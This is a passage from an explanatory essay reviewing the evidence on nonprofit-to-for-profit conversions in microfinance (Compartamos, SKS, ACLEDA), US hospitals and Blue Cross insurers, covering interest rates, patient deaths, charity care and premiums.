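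Danel and his co-founder Carlos Labarthe defended the bank in *A Letter to Our Peers*, where they argued that microfinance must be sustainable and that its main contribution is to expand the market. Compartamos had more than 900,000 clients by mid-2008, and The Economist counted seven new regulated competitors since the bank had begun to pursue profit. Matthew Bishop, co-author of *Philanthrocapitalism*, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Compartamos had almost certainly grown faster as a company than it would have as a charity.

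That is an argument for conversion more than for listing. Before the share sale, the number of borrowers grew by 46 percent a year between 2000 and 2006, compared with 24 percent in the charity's last years. The sale brought the bank no money to lend, though the listing could still have helped indirectly, for instance by making it easier for the bank to borrow.

Accion conceded in InSight that Compartamos could have charged somewhat less. It argued that access mattered more to clients than price, and that retained profits had been the best way to finance growth before investors trusted the company. It also said that the listing had hardly changed how the bank was run. No buyer received more than 1 percent of the bank, whereas a private sale to one large bank or fund could have given that buyer real influence. Small, dispersed shareholders do have less control over management, but they can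 still sell their shares if profits disappoint them.

Both sides expected competition to bring interest rates down, although Rosenberg warned that it would take a long time. In 2009, two years after the listing, credit was still expensive. By one calculation, Mexico's ten largest microfinance lenders charged an average of 132 percent a year, and Compartamos charged 116 percent. These are annualized rates for a standard loan, so they are not comparable with the portfolio yields above.

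### Did the loans help borrowers?

A loan at 110 percent interest can still be worth taking if the borrower earns more than that from the money. Earlier research had estimated that extra capital in very small Mexican businesses returned around 200 percent. *Microcredit Impacts* (Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman, 2015) tested the effect of Compartamos's loans when the bank expanded into northern Sonora, near the Arizona border.

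The researchers divided the area into 250 neighbourhoods and towns and randomly chose half of them to receive the loans, starting in 2009. Violence later forced them to drop 12 places. In the chosen places, loan officers went door to door offering women 16-week group loans at about 110 percent annual interest. The bank was not supposed to lend elsewhere until the research was over. An independent firm then surveyed 16,560 women who had a business, wanted to start one or would consider borrowing. It reached those in the chosen places an average of 27 months after the bank arrived.

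About 19 percent of the women in the randomly chosen places had borrowed from Compartamos, compared with 6 percent elsewhere, where some women got around the address checks. The researchers compared everyone in the two sets of places, whether or not they had borrowed. This preserved the benefit of random selection but diluted the results. Because borrowing rates differed by only 13 percentage points, the effect on a borrower would be roughly eight times the measured average, if the loans did not affect anyone else.

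| Business result over two weeks | Average without the loan offer | Estimated effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 450 pesos | +121 pesos |
| Expenses | 327 pesos | +119 pesos |
| Profit | 145 pesos | 0 pesos |

Existing businesses grew, but Angelucci and colleagues found no increase in profit, household income or the number of businesses. Women gained slightly more say in household decisions and scored better on measures of depression and trust. Fewer households had to sell belongings to repay a loan. Of the 37 outcomes, 12 changed by a statistically significant amount, mostly for the better. The researchers also found little sign that the loans hurt people who were already worst off, which is evidence against a widespread debt trap but does not rule out serious harm to some borrowers.

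The near-zero estimate for profit is also imprecise. Its standard error is 39 pesos, so the data are compatible with an average gain or loss of up to about 76 pesos, more than half of the usual profit. The experiment provides stronger evidence against a large change in borrowers' lives than it does for no effect at all.

The Compartamos experiment cannot show the effect of listing, because the bank had already been listed for two years when the experiment began. The two groups of women differed only in whether the bank offered them loans. A test of listing would have to compare these loans with the ones an unlisted Compartamos would have made. However, the study does report that Mexican nonprofits charged comparable rates for loans of this size. The stock market is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the loans were expensive, though this does not show that Compartamos needed its profit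 margin.

### SKS and the Andhra Pradesh crisis

SKS began in the late 1990s as a charity in the southern Indian state of Andhra Pradesh and moved its lending into a company in 2005. By March 2010 it had 5.79 million borrowers and $653 million in outstanding loans, according to Baide of the news service MicroCapital. Its investors included the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital and a hedge fund. The public offering that summer raised $358 million. Slightly under half of the shares sold were new, so SKS received new capital, unlike Compartamos.

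The shares began trading in August. In October the state government issued an emergency ordinance against the whole industry, after officials and newspapers linked dozens of suicides to microfinance debt. Lenders had to register with district authorities before they could continue lending or collecting. The ordinance also limited the total interest on a loan to the amount borrowed and made coercive collection a crime. Some politicians told borrowers not to repay. Most borrowers stopped repaying, and private microfinance in the state almost entirely shut down.

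Yunus blamed commercialization, which he dated to about 2005, and the crisis is consistent with lending that grew too fast. SKS's large rivals Spandana and SHARE, neither of them listed, faced the same defaults. In 2006, four years before the SKS offering, officials in the state's Krishna district closed branches of both companies after similar complaints about interest and collection. *Growth and Vulnerabilities in Microfinance* (Chen, Rasmussen and Reille, 2010) describes repayment crises in Nicaragua, Morocco, Bosnia and Pakistan that followed rapid growth without any wave of listings.

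Two months of trading was also too short for new shareholders to change how SKS made loans. But the prospect of a listing could have changed its lending earlier, because a lender that grows quickly can sell its shares for more. MFTransparency's *What Do IPOs Bring to Microfinance* argues that early investors' hopes of a large payout are a main motive for such offerings, and that more and more clients had several loans at once. The Associated Press reported in 2012 that investigations commissioned by SKS had linked its employees to several borrowers' suicides, a link the company disputed. If the rush to list encouraged reckless lending, comparing SKS before and after August 2010 would miss the effect. Comparing it with Spandana and SHARE would not solve the problem either, because both were considering offerings too.

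The offering may also have made SKS a political target by showing how much money investors could make from poor borrowers. The timing makes this plausible, but the state had clashed with private lenders before, as they competed with its own programme of village savings and credit groups. But the new capital also helped SKS absorb its losses, while several unlisted rivals had to renegotiate their debts with banks.

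In *Measuring the Equilibrium Impacts of Credit*, Breza and Kinnan (2021) studied how the loss of credit affected households outside Andhra Pradesh. The ordinance applied only within the state, but lenders with many loans there lost money and had to cut back elsewhere, including in places where borrowers were still repaying. Breza and Kinnan compared districts that had relied on these lenders with districts whose lenders had little business in Andhra Pradesh, before and after the crisis.

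Daily wages for casual labour fell in the more exposed districts, as did households' wage earnings and consumption. Wages fell more in work that serves local customers, such as construction and services, than in work whose products sell elsewhere. This suggests that households with less credit spent less, which reduced demand for their neighbours' labour. People who had never taken a microloan could therefore lose income. The Sonora experiment could have missed much of this kind of effect because it compared neighbourhoods that often shared a labour market.

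The finding complicates the case against commercial lenders, because their credit supported wages while it lasted, even if some borrowers had too much of it, and its sudden loss did harm. But the finding measures the harm from losing credit and doesn't directly show who should own the lenders. An unlisted lender with the same concentration of loans in one state would have passed on the same shock.

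### ACLEDA and debt in Cambodia

ACLEDA began in 1993 as a Cambodian development charity, became a commercial bank in 2003 and listed on the Cambodia Securities Exchange in May 2020. It sold about 1 percent of its shares to the public, for roughly $17 million, so outside investors gained almost no control.

Cambodian borrowers often pledge their land as security, and a household that cannot repay may have to sell it. The human rights group Licadho and the housing organization Sahmakum Teang Tnaut documented such sales in *Collateral Damage* in 2019, a year before ACLEDA went public. The report covered several lenders and relied on interviews with a small number of affected families, so it showed that the harm was real but not how common it was. A broader German-funded study by Frank Bliss, *Micro Finance in Cambodia* (2022), also found that households were selling land to repay loans and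 treated over-indebtedness as a serious national problem.

In 2023 the IFC's independent watchdog, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, opened an investigation into the IFC's support for six Cambodian lenders after borrowers complained of coerced land sales and other abuses. Of the six, only ACLEDA had shares on the Cambodian exchange. It is hard to trace the problem to ACLEDA's listing because there were also complaints about the other five lenders, and there is evidence of land sales from before ACLEDA listed in 2020.

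## What happened to care and charity when nonprofit hospitals became for-profit?

Hospital conversions are easier to study than microfinance conversions because several hundred American hospitals have converted, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, records its patients' treatment and deaths. Hospitals' finances usually improved after conversion, and death rates rose only briefly, if at all. The evidence on charity care and unprofitable services is less reassuring.

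### Which hospitals converted, and why

The 330 conversions that Cutler and Horwitz counted came in waves. In the 1970s, five to ten hospitals converted each year, more than half of them with fewer than 100 beds. Conversions rose to 29 in 1986, soon after Medicare began paying a fixed price for each admission based on the diagnosis, which made many boards fear for their revenue. Conversions slowed when the new system did less damage than expected, then jumped to 44 in 1995. By then, nearly half of the converting hospitals had more than 200 beds.

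Money was the most common reason nonprofit hospitals converted. Directors of a failing hospital also sometimes preferred a national chain to a takeover by the local rival they had competed with for decades. Managers could gain job security, and doctors could receive an ownership stake, which a nonprofit cannot legally offer. Some boards decided they could improve public health more by selling the hospital and spending the money elsewhere.

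In *Hospital Ownership Conversions*, Sloan (2002) reviewed case studies of 16 hospitals that changed owners between 1993 and 1996, not all from nonprofit to for-profit. All but one reported financial stress or expected it. Nearly all said they could not compete for contracts with managed-care insurers, which steer their members to selected hospitals. Hospitals rarely changed owners because they wanted to change their mission. One exception was Wesley Medical Center in Wichita, whose directors thought its money could do more good elsewhere.

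### What changed in Wichita and Denver

Wesley had about $80 million of buildings and equipment when the for-profit chain HCA bought it in 1985. HCA added about $50 million within a year, largely for new centres for reproductive health and for heart and lung rehabilitation. The hospital reported losses until 1990. Its profit margin then recovered to between 2 and 5 percent and reached 10 to 15 percent after HCA merged into Columbia/HCA in 1993. Wesley's two main rivals, both Catholic nonprofits, had a combined margin of 1 to 2 percent until 1993.

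Cutler and Horwitz suspected that much of the gain came from Medicare's payment rules. A patient with a broken hip needs surgery and then help learning to walk again. Medicare paid once if a hospital provided both during one stay, but twice for much the same care if the hospital moved the patient to a separate rehabilitation unit after surgery. HCA opened a rehabilitation hospital in Wichita in 1992, and Wesley's Medicare revenue per admission rose sharply.

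The nonprofit rivals soon did the same. Wichita had 49 rehabilitation beds in 1985 and 160 in 1995. By then the Catholic hospitals had merged and were earning a 7 percent margin. For-profit competition in Wichita seemed to change how the nonprofits behaved, whereas Hansmann had argued that competition from nonprofits forces for-profit hospitals to keep their quality high. Taxpayers covered most of the cost.

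Kathleen Kenyon, the general counsel of a nonprofit health system in Montana, objected to this interpretation in a comment published with Cutler and Horwitz's chapter. She pointed out that rehabilitation units may be better and cheaper places to recover than ordinary hospital wards, so the nonprofits could have had good medical reasons to build them. Data on how well patients recovered would help settle the question, but the case study has none.

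Columbia also cut costs. The average Medicare stay at Wesley fell from 8.1 days in 1992 to 6.6 days in 1995, though stays at the Catholic hospitals were getting shorter too. Wesley eliminated 204 jobs in January 1996 and announced a year later that it would cut 383 more. The loss of nurses and nursing aides caused friction with the doctors, many of whom moved some of their patients to the Catholic hospitals. A group of orthopaedic surgeons opened their own 11-bed hospital, which treated no Medicaid patients in its first year. Wesley's share of all Wichita patients fell, but its share of the city's Medicaid patients stayed level or rose.

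In Denver, the two hospitals that AMI bought in 1985 became less profitable at first, with their margin falling from about 8 percent to a loss in 1989 and 1990. Like Wesley, they retained Medicaid patients better than other patients. After the same hospitals entered the joint venture with Columbia in 1995, staff per occupied bed fell by 15 percent within about two years. According to newspaper reports, Columbia's managers had wanted layoffs, but HealthOne's directors vetoed them and made Columbia redo the budget. The staff reductions came instead from not replacing people who left.

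### Did more patients die?

Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals tend to be in different places, which makes them hard to compare. A for-profit chain may choose a suburb where most people have good insurance. *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?* (Picone, Chou and Sloan, 2002) avoided this problem by following hospitals that changed owners but stayed where they were. The study linked Medicare records to a national survey of older people, which gave it 73,503 admissions between 1984 and 1995. Of these, 2,592 were at 133 hospitals that converted to for-profit from nonprofit or government ownership.

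The researchers compared patients' risk of dying at different times before and after conversion. They adjusted for age, illness, disability and other characteristics, as well as for permanent differences between hospitals and for regional trends.

| Time of admission | Patients who died within a year | Adjusted difference from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more years before conversion | 24.8% | |
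| Three to four years before | 29.4% | −0.1 points |
| One to two years before | 26.6% | −1.9 points |
| Year of conversion | 24.8% | −0.1 points |
| One to two years after | 38.7% | +9.2 points |
| Three or more years after | 33.2% | +0.1 points |

The adjusted risk of death rose by about 9 percentage points one to two years after conversion, then returned to its earlier level. Spending on wages dropped sharply in the year of conversion and employment was lowest one to two years afterwards, but both later recovered somewhat. Operating margins ended up 6 percentage points higher than they had been five or more years before conversion. Picone and colleagues suggest that new managers cut skilled staff to raise profits, then partly reversed the cuts after seeing what happened to patients.

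Deaths did not rise at the 81 hospitals in the study that converted away from for-profit ownership, which suggests that the direction of the change mattered, not just the disruption that any change of owner might cause.

However, the evidence for the rise in deaths is thin. Judging by the study's averages, only about 200 of the 73,503 admissions were to hospitals that had converted one or two years earlier. The increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 17 percentage points. Deaths within 30 days and within six months also rose, but not significantly in statistical terms. When the researchers adjusted for differences between local areas instead of individual hospitals, the increase was larger and part of it lasted beyond three years. Sloan's analysis of hospital discharges from 1988 to 1996 found no increase in deaths during the hospital stay, though pneumonia complications became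 more common after conversion.

Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha did a much larger study, which Cutler (2014) assessed in *Who Benefits From Health System Change?* They examined 237 nonprofit hospitals that converted in the 2000s and matched each with up to three nonprofit hospitals of similar size and teaching status in the same region. Healio's *Converted for-profit hospitals improved revenues, not outcomes* (2014) reports 1.8 million patients at the converting hospitals and 4.8 million at the 631 comparison hospitals.

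Before conversion, the typical converter lost 6.6 cents on every dollar it earned from patient care. Income from other sources reduced its overall loss to 1.2 percent of revenue. HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014) reports these changes from before conversion to after it:

| | Hospitals that converted | Comparison hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Total profit margin | +2.2 points | +0.4 points |
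| Use of recommended treatments | +6.0 points | +5.6 points |
| Death rate among Medicare patients | +0.1 points | +0.2 points |

Only the difference in profit margins was statistically significant. The researchers found no relative change in death rates among poor or disabled Medicare patients, in nurse staffing or in the proportion of patients who were on Medicaid, Black or Hispanic. The study covered far more patients than the earlier result, which rested on roughly 200 admissions, so it is much stronger evidence about death rates and makes a large increase in deaths after conversions in the 2000s very unlikely.

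Chance may explain part of the disagreement, but hospitals' circumstances had also changed. Picone's data begin in 1984, when hospitals were adjusting to Medicare's fixed prices and had a new reason to spend less on each stay. The conversions of the 1990s also took place before Hospital Compare, a national programme that monitors hospital quality, as Joynt's team noted in a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* Joynt told U.S. News & World Report in *From non-profit to for-profit* (2014) that public reporting and competition for patients may discourage hospitals from sacrificing quality for profit. If she is right, conversion is least likely to harm the kinds of quality that outsiders can see, as Glaeser and Shleifer's model also implies.

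The results are harder to interpret because the converting hospitals were in financial distress, with lower profit margins than the hospitals Joynt's team matched them with. If their care would otherwise have deteriorated, an unchanged death rate is an achievement. On the other hand, hospitals often recover somewhat after terrible years, whoever owns them. Shen (2003), in *Changes in Hospital Performance after Ownership Conversions*, found that profit margins rose after conversions to either government or for-profit ownership.

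The source of the extra profit is also unclear. Medicare payments and patient numbers had not changed. Cutler suggests that the new owners might have negotiated higher prices with private insurers, run the hospitals more cheaply, or moved debts and office costs to the parent company's accounts. Of these, only running the hospitals more cheaply would make them more efficient.

Jha told the Harvard Gazette in *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014) that anyone trying to improve hospital care would find for-profit status "a distraction". That is reasonable for the kinds of quality his team measured. More recent research, which mostly compares existing hospitals rather than following conversions, is less favourable to for-profits on some other measures. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71 percent of nurses at for-profit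 hospitals said staffing was unsafe, compared with 54 percent at nonprofits. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that heart attack patients at for-profit hospitals were slightly less likely to die during their stay (6.3 percent, against 6.5 percent) but more likely to be readmitted within 30 days. These gaps could reflect where for-profit hospitals are and whom they treat, so they don't show what conversion does.

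### Did hospitals treat fewer people who could not pay?

Joynt's team had no reliable measure of charity care and said they could not rule out a decline. Among older studies that tried to measure it, Thorpe, Florence and Seiber (2000) found that uncompensated care fell after nonprofit hospitals became for-profit. KFF Health News' article on the study, *Uncompensated Care Declines when Not-for-Profit Hospitals Convert to For-Profit*, also describes a large reduction at public hospitals that converted, most of them small and rural. The researchers warned that uninsured people in those areas could lose access to hospital care.

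An earlier study, however, found no consistent decline in uncompensated care at 17 nonprofit hospitals in California that investor-owned companies bought between 1980 and 1992, according to California Healthline's *FOR-PROFIT CONVERSIONS*. The study compared the three years before each purchase with the three years after. A report for the Commonwealth Fund (2001) reached a similar conclusion after reviewing several statistical studies of conversions from nonprofit ownership. Sloan found no change in hospitals' tendency to admit patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid.

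Some of this disagreement comes from counting different things. Public hospitals are often the last resort for people without insurance, so they have more charity care to lose, and a study that includes many of them is likely to find a bigger drop. Sloan counted admissions, but much charity care is given in emergency rooms to patients who are never admitted. A converted hospital could therefore provide much less free care while admitting the same mix of patients. The dollar totals are also imperfect because they include bad debt, which can rise when a hospital charges higher prices to people who cannot pay.

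Kenyon suggested that total spending on free care might also fail to reflect how hospitals use the money. Two hospitals could spend the same amount, but one might direct it to the people who most need it, or have staff who help patients find services elsewhere. She expected many benefits of nonprofit ownership to come from this sort of work, which seldom appears in the accounts.

### Did hospitals cut unprofitable services?

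Cutler, discussing Joynt's results with U.S. News & World Report, worried about for-profit hospitals' skill at finding profitable work because "there's no real relation between what's profitable and what's socially valuable". A hospital's profit on a service depends on how much insurers pay compared with what the service costs. Joint replacements are profitable, while emergency psychiatric care often loses money, however much a patient needs it. A hospital that closes its psychiatric ward can therefore serve its community worse even if it treats every admitted patient well.

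Cutler nonetheless thought the conversions in Joynt's study had done more good than harm, because they stabilized weak hospitals without hurting patients. But that study did not look at which services the hospitals offered. *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?* (Horwitz, 2005) compared the availability of more than 30 services at urban hospitals. According to Cutler's summary of research in this area, for-profit hospitals are more likely than nonprofits to invest in profitable services and avoid unprofitable ones.

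Herpfer and colleagues' state-law method provides the best evidence that conversion causes such a shift. Hospitals that became for-profit spent less on emergency rooms, treated fewer Medicaid patients and were less likely to provide social workers. They had fewer intensive care beds for non-surgical patients but more for surgical patients, who are more profitable. They also spent less on staff and buildings.

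The direction of these changes is more believable than their size. Herpfer and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in their for-profit variable reduces emergency room spending by $55,000 per hospital bed. The variable is 1 for a for-profit hospital and 0 for a nonprofit, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5. A full conversion is therefore an increase of at least two standard deviations, which implies a cut of at least $110,000 per bed. But average spending was only about $40,000. The researchers suggest that the estimate is large because the hospitals behind it were probably in serious financial trouble. Even so, those hospitals could have cut that much only if they had been spending nearly three times the average before conversion.

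This finding on Medicaid may differ from Joynt's because the two studies used different measures and covered different periods. Joynt's team measured Medicaid patients as a share of all patients, while Herpfer's measured the days Medicaid patients spent in hospital per bed. If a hospital's patient numbers fell by the same percentage in every group, its Medicaid days per bed would fall but the Medicaid share would stay the same.

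Patients rated their care lower after conversion, but the researchers had too little data to use the state laws for this result, so the hospitals' earlier problems could be responsible. The evidence on health is even weaker. Herpfer and colleagues reported in a 2023 draft that local health outcomes deteriorated after conversions. In the 2024 version, they found that conversion raises local medical costs but found no measurable link to local death rates.

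The changes also did not clearly make hospitals more profitable overall. Picone's and Joynt's teams found an increase in total profitability, but Herpfer and colleagues found no significant one. They point out that a converted hospital starts paying taxes and receives less in donations and grants. If this lost support roughly cancels out the savings, the public had been paying nonprofit hospitals about as much as their unprofitable services cost.

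Tax rules may help explain why hospitals change after conversion, even if nonprofit managers are no more generous than for-profit ones. To remain tax-exempt, American hospitals are expected to run an emergency room open to everyone and accept Medicaid patients, among other conditions. Conversion ends the exemption, which removes a strong financial reason to keep doing so. Conversion also changes hospital boards. In a smaller set of hospitals with data on directors, it made boards 27 percentage points more likely to include someone with a business or law degree and 38 percentage points less likely to include a doctor.

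Public ownership may affect hospitals' behaviour more than nonprofit status does. Herpfer and colleagues describe a study by Mark Duggan (2000) of a change in how California paid hospitals. Private nonprofit and for-profit hospitals responded similarly to the new financial incentive, while public hospitals responded differently, and Duggan concluded that ownership was a main influence on behaviour. Duggan and colleagues later confirmed this in a study of hospital takeovers. This difference between public and private hospitals would help explain why Thorpe's team saw such a large fall in free care when public hospitals converted. About a quarter of the 509 converters in Herpfer's study had been public hospitals, so the average effect for private nonprofits alone could be smaller than the study's overall average.

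### Chains, debt and private equity

Most conversions also bring a hospital into a larger company. In Herpfer's data, 57 percent of converting hospitals were independent beforehand and only 17 percent remained so. Any chain, for-profit or nonprofit, can share billing systems and bargain harder with insurers. The case studies Sloan reviewed suggest that joining a chain changed decision-making more than the new legal form did. Researchers cannot use the state laws to separate these effects, because a law that stops a conversion usually also stops the hospital from joining a for-profit chain. Some of what researchers attribute to the profit motive may therefore be due to decisions made at a distant head office.

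Private equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money and often a great deal of debt, funded about 20 percent of the conversions in Herpfer and colleagues' study. Most research on private equity in health care concerns nursing homes, which were mostly for-profit already. Gupta and colleagues (2021, cited in Herpfer et al.) found that after private equity buyouts, patients' health worsened and nursing homes complied less with care standards. Because these buyouts mostly replaced one kind of investor with another, they provide little evidence about what happens when a nonprofit converts, though the finding is a reason to consider who the buyer is.

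After HCA bought Wesley, HCA's managers took the company private in a $3.6 billion leveraged buyout. HCA then charged the hospital $12.4 million for interest and loan costs, which contributed to Wesley's reported losses in the late 1980s. AMI's buyout stalled the patient tower in Denver. The hospitals were already for-profit, so neither buyout changed their legal form. But conversion had exposed them to this risk, because a buyout firm cannot buy shares in a nonprofit.

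A converted hospital can also close. A national study summarized by the Commonwealth Fund found that 11 percent of private nonprofit hospitals that converted around 1990 had closed by 1995. *For-profit hospitals as anchor institutions in the United States* covers 2008 to 2017 and reports 169 closures. For-profit hospitals accounted for 62 of them, or 37 percent, but only 16 percent of the yearly observations. For-profit chains often buy failing hospitals, so for-profit ownership did not necessarily cause these closures. But Joynt's team measured results only two years after conversion, which is too soon to know whether the hospitals Cutler described as stabilized were secure in the long term.

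## What happened to premiums and coverage when Blue Cross plans converted?

Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers converted in 16 American states between the early 1990s and 2003. Employers' premiums did not rise on average afterwards, but they rose roughly 10 percent where the converting insurer had a large market share. The proportion of people with insurance did not fall, though converted insurers probably became more selective about whom they covered. State regulators refused several conversions, so researchers can compare the insurers that converted with those whose attempts were blocked.

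### Insurers of last resort

Blue Cross plans began as a way to prepay for hospital care. Justin Kimball, a university administrator in Dallas, proposed one to the city's teachers in 1929. The stock market crash that October made them more interested, according to a Consumer Reports history of the plans (2013).

Lieber (2017), in *Does Health Insurance Coverage Fall when Nonprofit Insurers Become For-Profits?*, describes the bargain that states made with the early plans. By the early 1930s, a typical plan provided 21 days of hospital care for 50 cents to $2 a month. Many state insurance departments regarded this as insurance, which only companies with enough capital could sell. States let the plans operate as nonprofits instead, with tax breaks and exemptions from some insurance rules. In exchange, the plans were to cover the "bad risks", people other insurers refused or would cover only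 at very high prices. Blue Shield plans, which paid doctors' bills, had similar privileges. In the early 1960s, several executives told a researcher that they would prefer ordinary regulation to expectations they considered impossible, which suggests that the duty had some force.

Blue Cross plans lost their federal tax exemption in 1987, though many kept their state exemptions. In 1994 the national association that licenses the Blue Cross and Blue Shield names dropped its rule that plans had to be nonprofit. Until then, a plan that sold shares to the public risked losing the name its customers knew. In *Health Plan Conversions*, Beaulieu (2003) counted 14 conversions by 2003 and explained that conversion was often a step towards merging with a for-profit company. The number of Blue plans fell from 63 in 1996 to 41 in 2003, as many merged.

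To convert, a plan applied to its state's insurance commissioner. Regulators often treated the plan's assets as public property and required it to give their value to a charity or the state. The new company could then list on a stock exchange or sell itself to a listed company. Virginia's Blue Cross plan became a for-profit company called Trigon in 1997 and put $175 million into a state trust fund, according to Indy Week's *Blue notes*. In 2002, Trigon was bought for $4.2 billion by Anthem, an Indiana insurer that was buying Blue plans across the country. Anthem had listed in 2001, so it could pay for such purchases with shares.

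### Early studies found little harm

Hall and Conover (2003), in *The Impact of Blue Cross Conversions on Accessibility, Affordability*, reviewed the early conversions using interviews, insurance data and state proceedings. In related research for North Carolina, they studied what happened in California, Georgia, Missouri and Virginia, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Blue Cross reorganizations in N.C., N.J. prompt fears on premiums, service*. They found little evidence that converted plans raised premiums faster than medical costs rose, or sharply changed their underwriting, the rules for deciding whom to cover and at what price. The clearest change was that converted plans bargained harder with hospitals and doctors for discounts.

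Hall and Conover concluded that the conversions had not seriously harmed affordability or access across whole states. But a statewide average can hide premium increases in cities where one insurer dominates. Hall and Conover also warned against using past conversions to predict effects in another state.

In a 2005 statistical study of health spending and the uninsured, the same two researchers and Jan Ostermann found no strong evidence that conversions changed how many people had coverage, according to Lieber.

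### Premiums rose where the converting plan was large

In *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?*, Dafny (2019) studied conversions in 11 states, covering 28 local markets, using data on a large national set of employers' health plans from 1997 to 2009. The main results concern "fully insured" plans, in which the insurer charges the employer a premium for the whole package and bears the cost of employees' care. In "self-insured" plans, the employer pays for the care and hires an insurer to administer the plan.

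The study used difference-in-differences. An earlier draft by Dafny and Subramaniam Ramanarayanan, which The Incidental Economist quotes, compared markets where the Blue plan converted with markets where it tried and failed. Premiums had followed similar trends in both groups before the conversions. This is a better comparison than one with insurers that never wanted to convert, because the plans in both groups had sought to convert.

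Across all the markets, premiums did not change significantly. In the draft, however, they rose by about 13 percent where the converting plan had held more than 20 percent of the market, the average share in the sample, and by roughly zero where it had held less. The online appendix to Dafny's published article repeats the analysis with a broader comparison group covering 47 states. Fully insured premiums in the large-share markets rose by 18 points on an index that averaged 190, or nearly 10 percent. The increase built up gradually:

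| Time relative to conversion | Change in premium index, large market share | Change in premium index, small market share |
|---|---|---|
| Three years before | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| Two years before | +0.4 | −3.8 |
| One year before | +4.1 | −6.4 |
| Year of conversion | +3.7 | −7.6 |
| One year after | +10.5 | −10.0 |
| Two years after | +15.5 | −10.5 |
| Three or more years after | +22.9 | −6.1 |

In the large-share markets, only the three increases after the year of conversion are statistically significant. Premiums there showed no clear rise before conversion, so it is less likely that they were already rising. None of the changes in the small-share markets are statistically significant.

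Rival insurers raised their prices too. In the large-share markets, the Blue plans' premiums rose by about 15 percent of their average level and rivals' by about 10 percent. Better insurance is unlikely to explain the increases, since most rivals were national companies that had not overhauled their local plans. Dafny also used employees' choices between plans to estimate how attractive the Blue plans were apart from price and other measured features. Dafny found no sign that they became more attractive after conversion, although this estimate was imprecise.

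Dropping any one state from the analysis leaves the increase between 16 and 20 points. But eight of the 11 states were Anthem's. Anthem was a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, until it converted and listed in 2001. If something else about Anthem changed around then, dropping one state at a time would not reveal it. The 28 markets also amount to far fewer than 28 independent tests.

The appendix also separates conversions by the insurer's earlier legal form. The premium index rose by about 12 points after mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, became for-profit. It fell by 14 points when nonprofits became for-profit directly, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The evidence for higher premiums therefore comes mainly from mutuals. This evidence is still relevant to what happens when investors arrive because mutuals, like nonprofits, have no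 outside shareholders. It is weaker evidence about nonprofits that convert directly to investor ownership, which happened in only three of the states.

### Why market share matters

An insurer with many competitors cannot raise its price much, whoever owns it, because customers will leave. Suppose that covering one member costs an insurer *c*, and that a 1 percent price increase drives away *e* percent of its members. In the standard economic model, the price that maximizes profit is

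*p* = *c* × *e* / (*e* − 1).

A nonprofit that only covers its costs charges *c*, so conversion can raise the price by at most *c* / (*e* − 1).

Suppose coverage costs $400 a month before conversion. A small insurer that loses 21 percent of its members for every 1 percent increase in its premium would charge $420 after converting. A large insurer that loses only 5 percent would charge $500, and its rivals could then raise their own prices without losing customers to it.

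A large market share doesn't guarantee that premiums will rise after conversion. If the nonprofit was already charging $500, conversion gives it no reason to charge more. Lower costs could also offset the increase. If new owners cut the large insurer's costs from $400 to $320, its most profitable price would be $400, and members would pay the same as before. Advocates of conversion hoped that larger scale and new technology would bring such savings, but any savings in Dafny's large-share markets were too small to prevent the increases. Dafny concludes, in a passage quoted in PNHP's *What happens when not-for-profit insurers convert to for-profit?*, that the results fit theories in which nonprofits care more about enrolling people than about profit.

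### Who gained coverage, and who may have lost it

Dafny found no significant change in the share of people with insurance. Medicaid enrolment rose by about 1.2 percentage points, from an average of around 13 percent of people under 65. Some families may have moved to Medicaid when private insurance became more expensive, which would keep the total stable while shifting part of the cost to taxpayers.

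Lieber found that coverage increased after conversion. His study used about two million survey responses from adults aged 22 to 64, covering 1987 to 2008, and included all 16 states with conversions. Private coverage in those states had fallen by 1.5 to 2 percentage points relative to other states in the 15 years before conversion. The decline stopped within a few years of conversion and then reversed. Five years after conversion, the share of people with any insurance was 1.4 points higher than the earlier trend implied, equivalent to about one million people. Studies that looked only for an immediate jump could have missed this gradual change.

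This estimate relies on the strong assumption that the decline would have continued without the conversions. Lieber checked it against the eight places, including the District of Columbia, where a conversion attempt failed. Private coverage did not recover similarly there. The estimated five-year change was −0.3 points, compared with +1.9 points where conversions succeeded. That makes it harder to argue that plans chose to convert when coverage was about to improve anyway.

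The coverage gains went only to healthy people without disabilities, and only in markets without community rating, a rule that limits how much more insurers can charge sick people. Both results suggest that converted plans became more selective, perhaps attracting healthy customers with lower prices while making insurance more expensive or harder to get for everyone else. Total coverage can therefore rise even as an insurer drifts from its mission of covering people whom others refused.

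In Dafny's data, the share of premiums that rival insurers spent on medical care rose by 3.4 percentage points after conversions, while the converted plans' share barely changed. Sicker customers may have moved to the rivals. If so, part of the rivals' price increases paid for more care rather than adding to profit, which slightly weakens the argument that market power explains all of the increases.

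Premiums and coverage could both have risen. Dafny found premium increases in employer plans in markets where the Blue plan was large. Lieber also counted people who bought their own insurance, and his data covered five more states, including California. Both studies cover a period when insurers could legally turn away many sick applicants. The Affordable Care Act has since restricted this, so a conversion today would probably do less harm to people in poor health.

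### Were the plans already acting like commercial insurers?

One defence of conversion is that the nonprofits had little mission left to lose. Federal auditors concluded in 1986 that the Blue plans set prices much as commercial insurers did, and Congress limited their tax exemption soon afterwards. Beaulieu notes that some people in industry and government still held this view when conversions were common. Lieber cites research on health maintenance organizations, which cover care from a set group of doctors and hospitals. Town and colleagues (2004) found no evidence that premiums, profits or patients' use of care changed when these organizations switched from nonprofit to for-profit.

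CareFirst owned the Blue plans in Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia. In the five years before it sought to convert, it gradually backed away from its traditional role as Maryland's insurer of last resort, according to the Abell Foundation's *Blue Cross Conversion* (2022). It withdrew from Medicaid, some Medicare programmes and a state programme for people with expensive medical needs.

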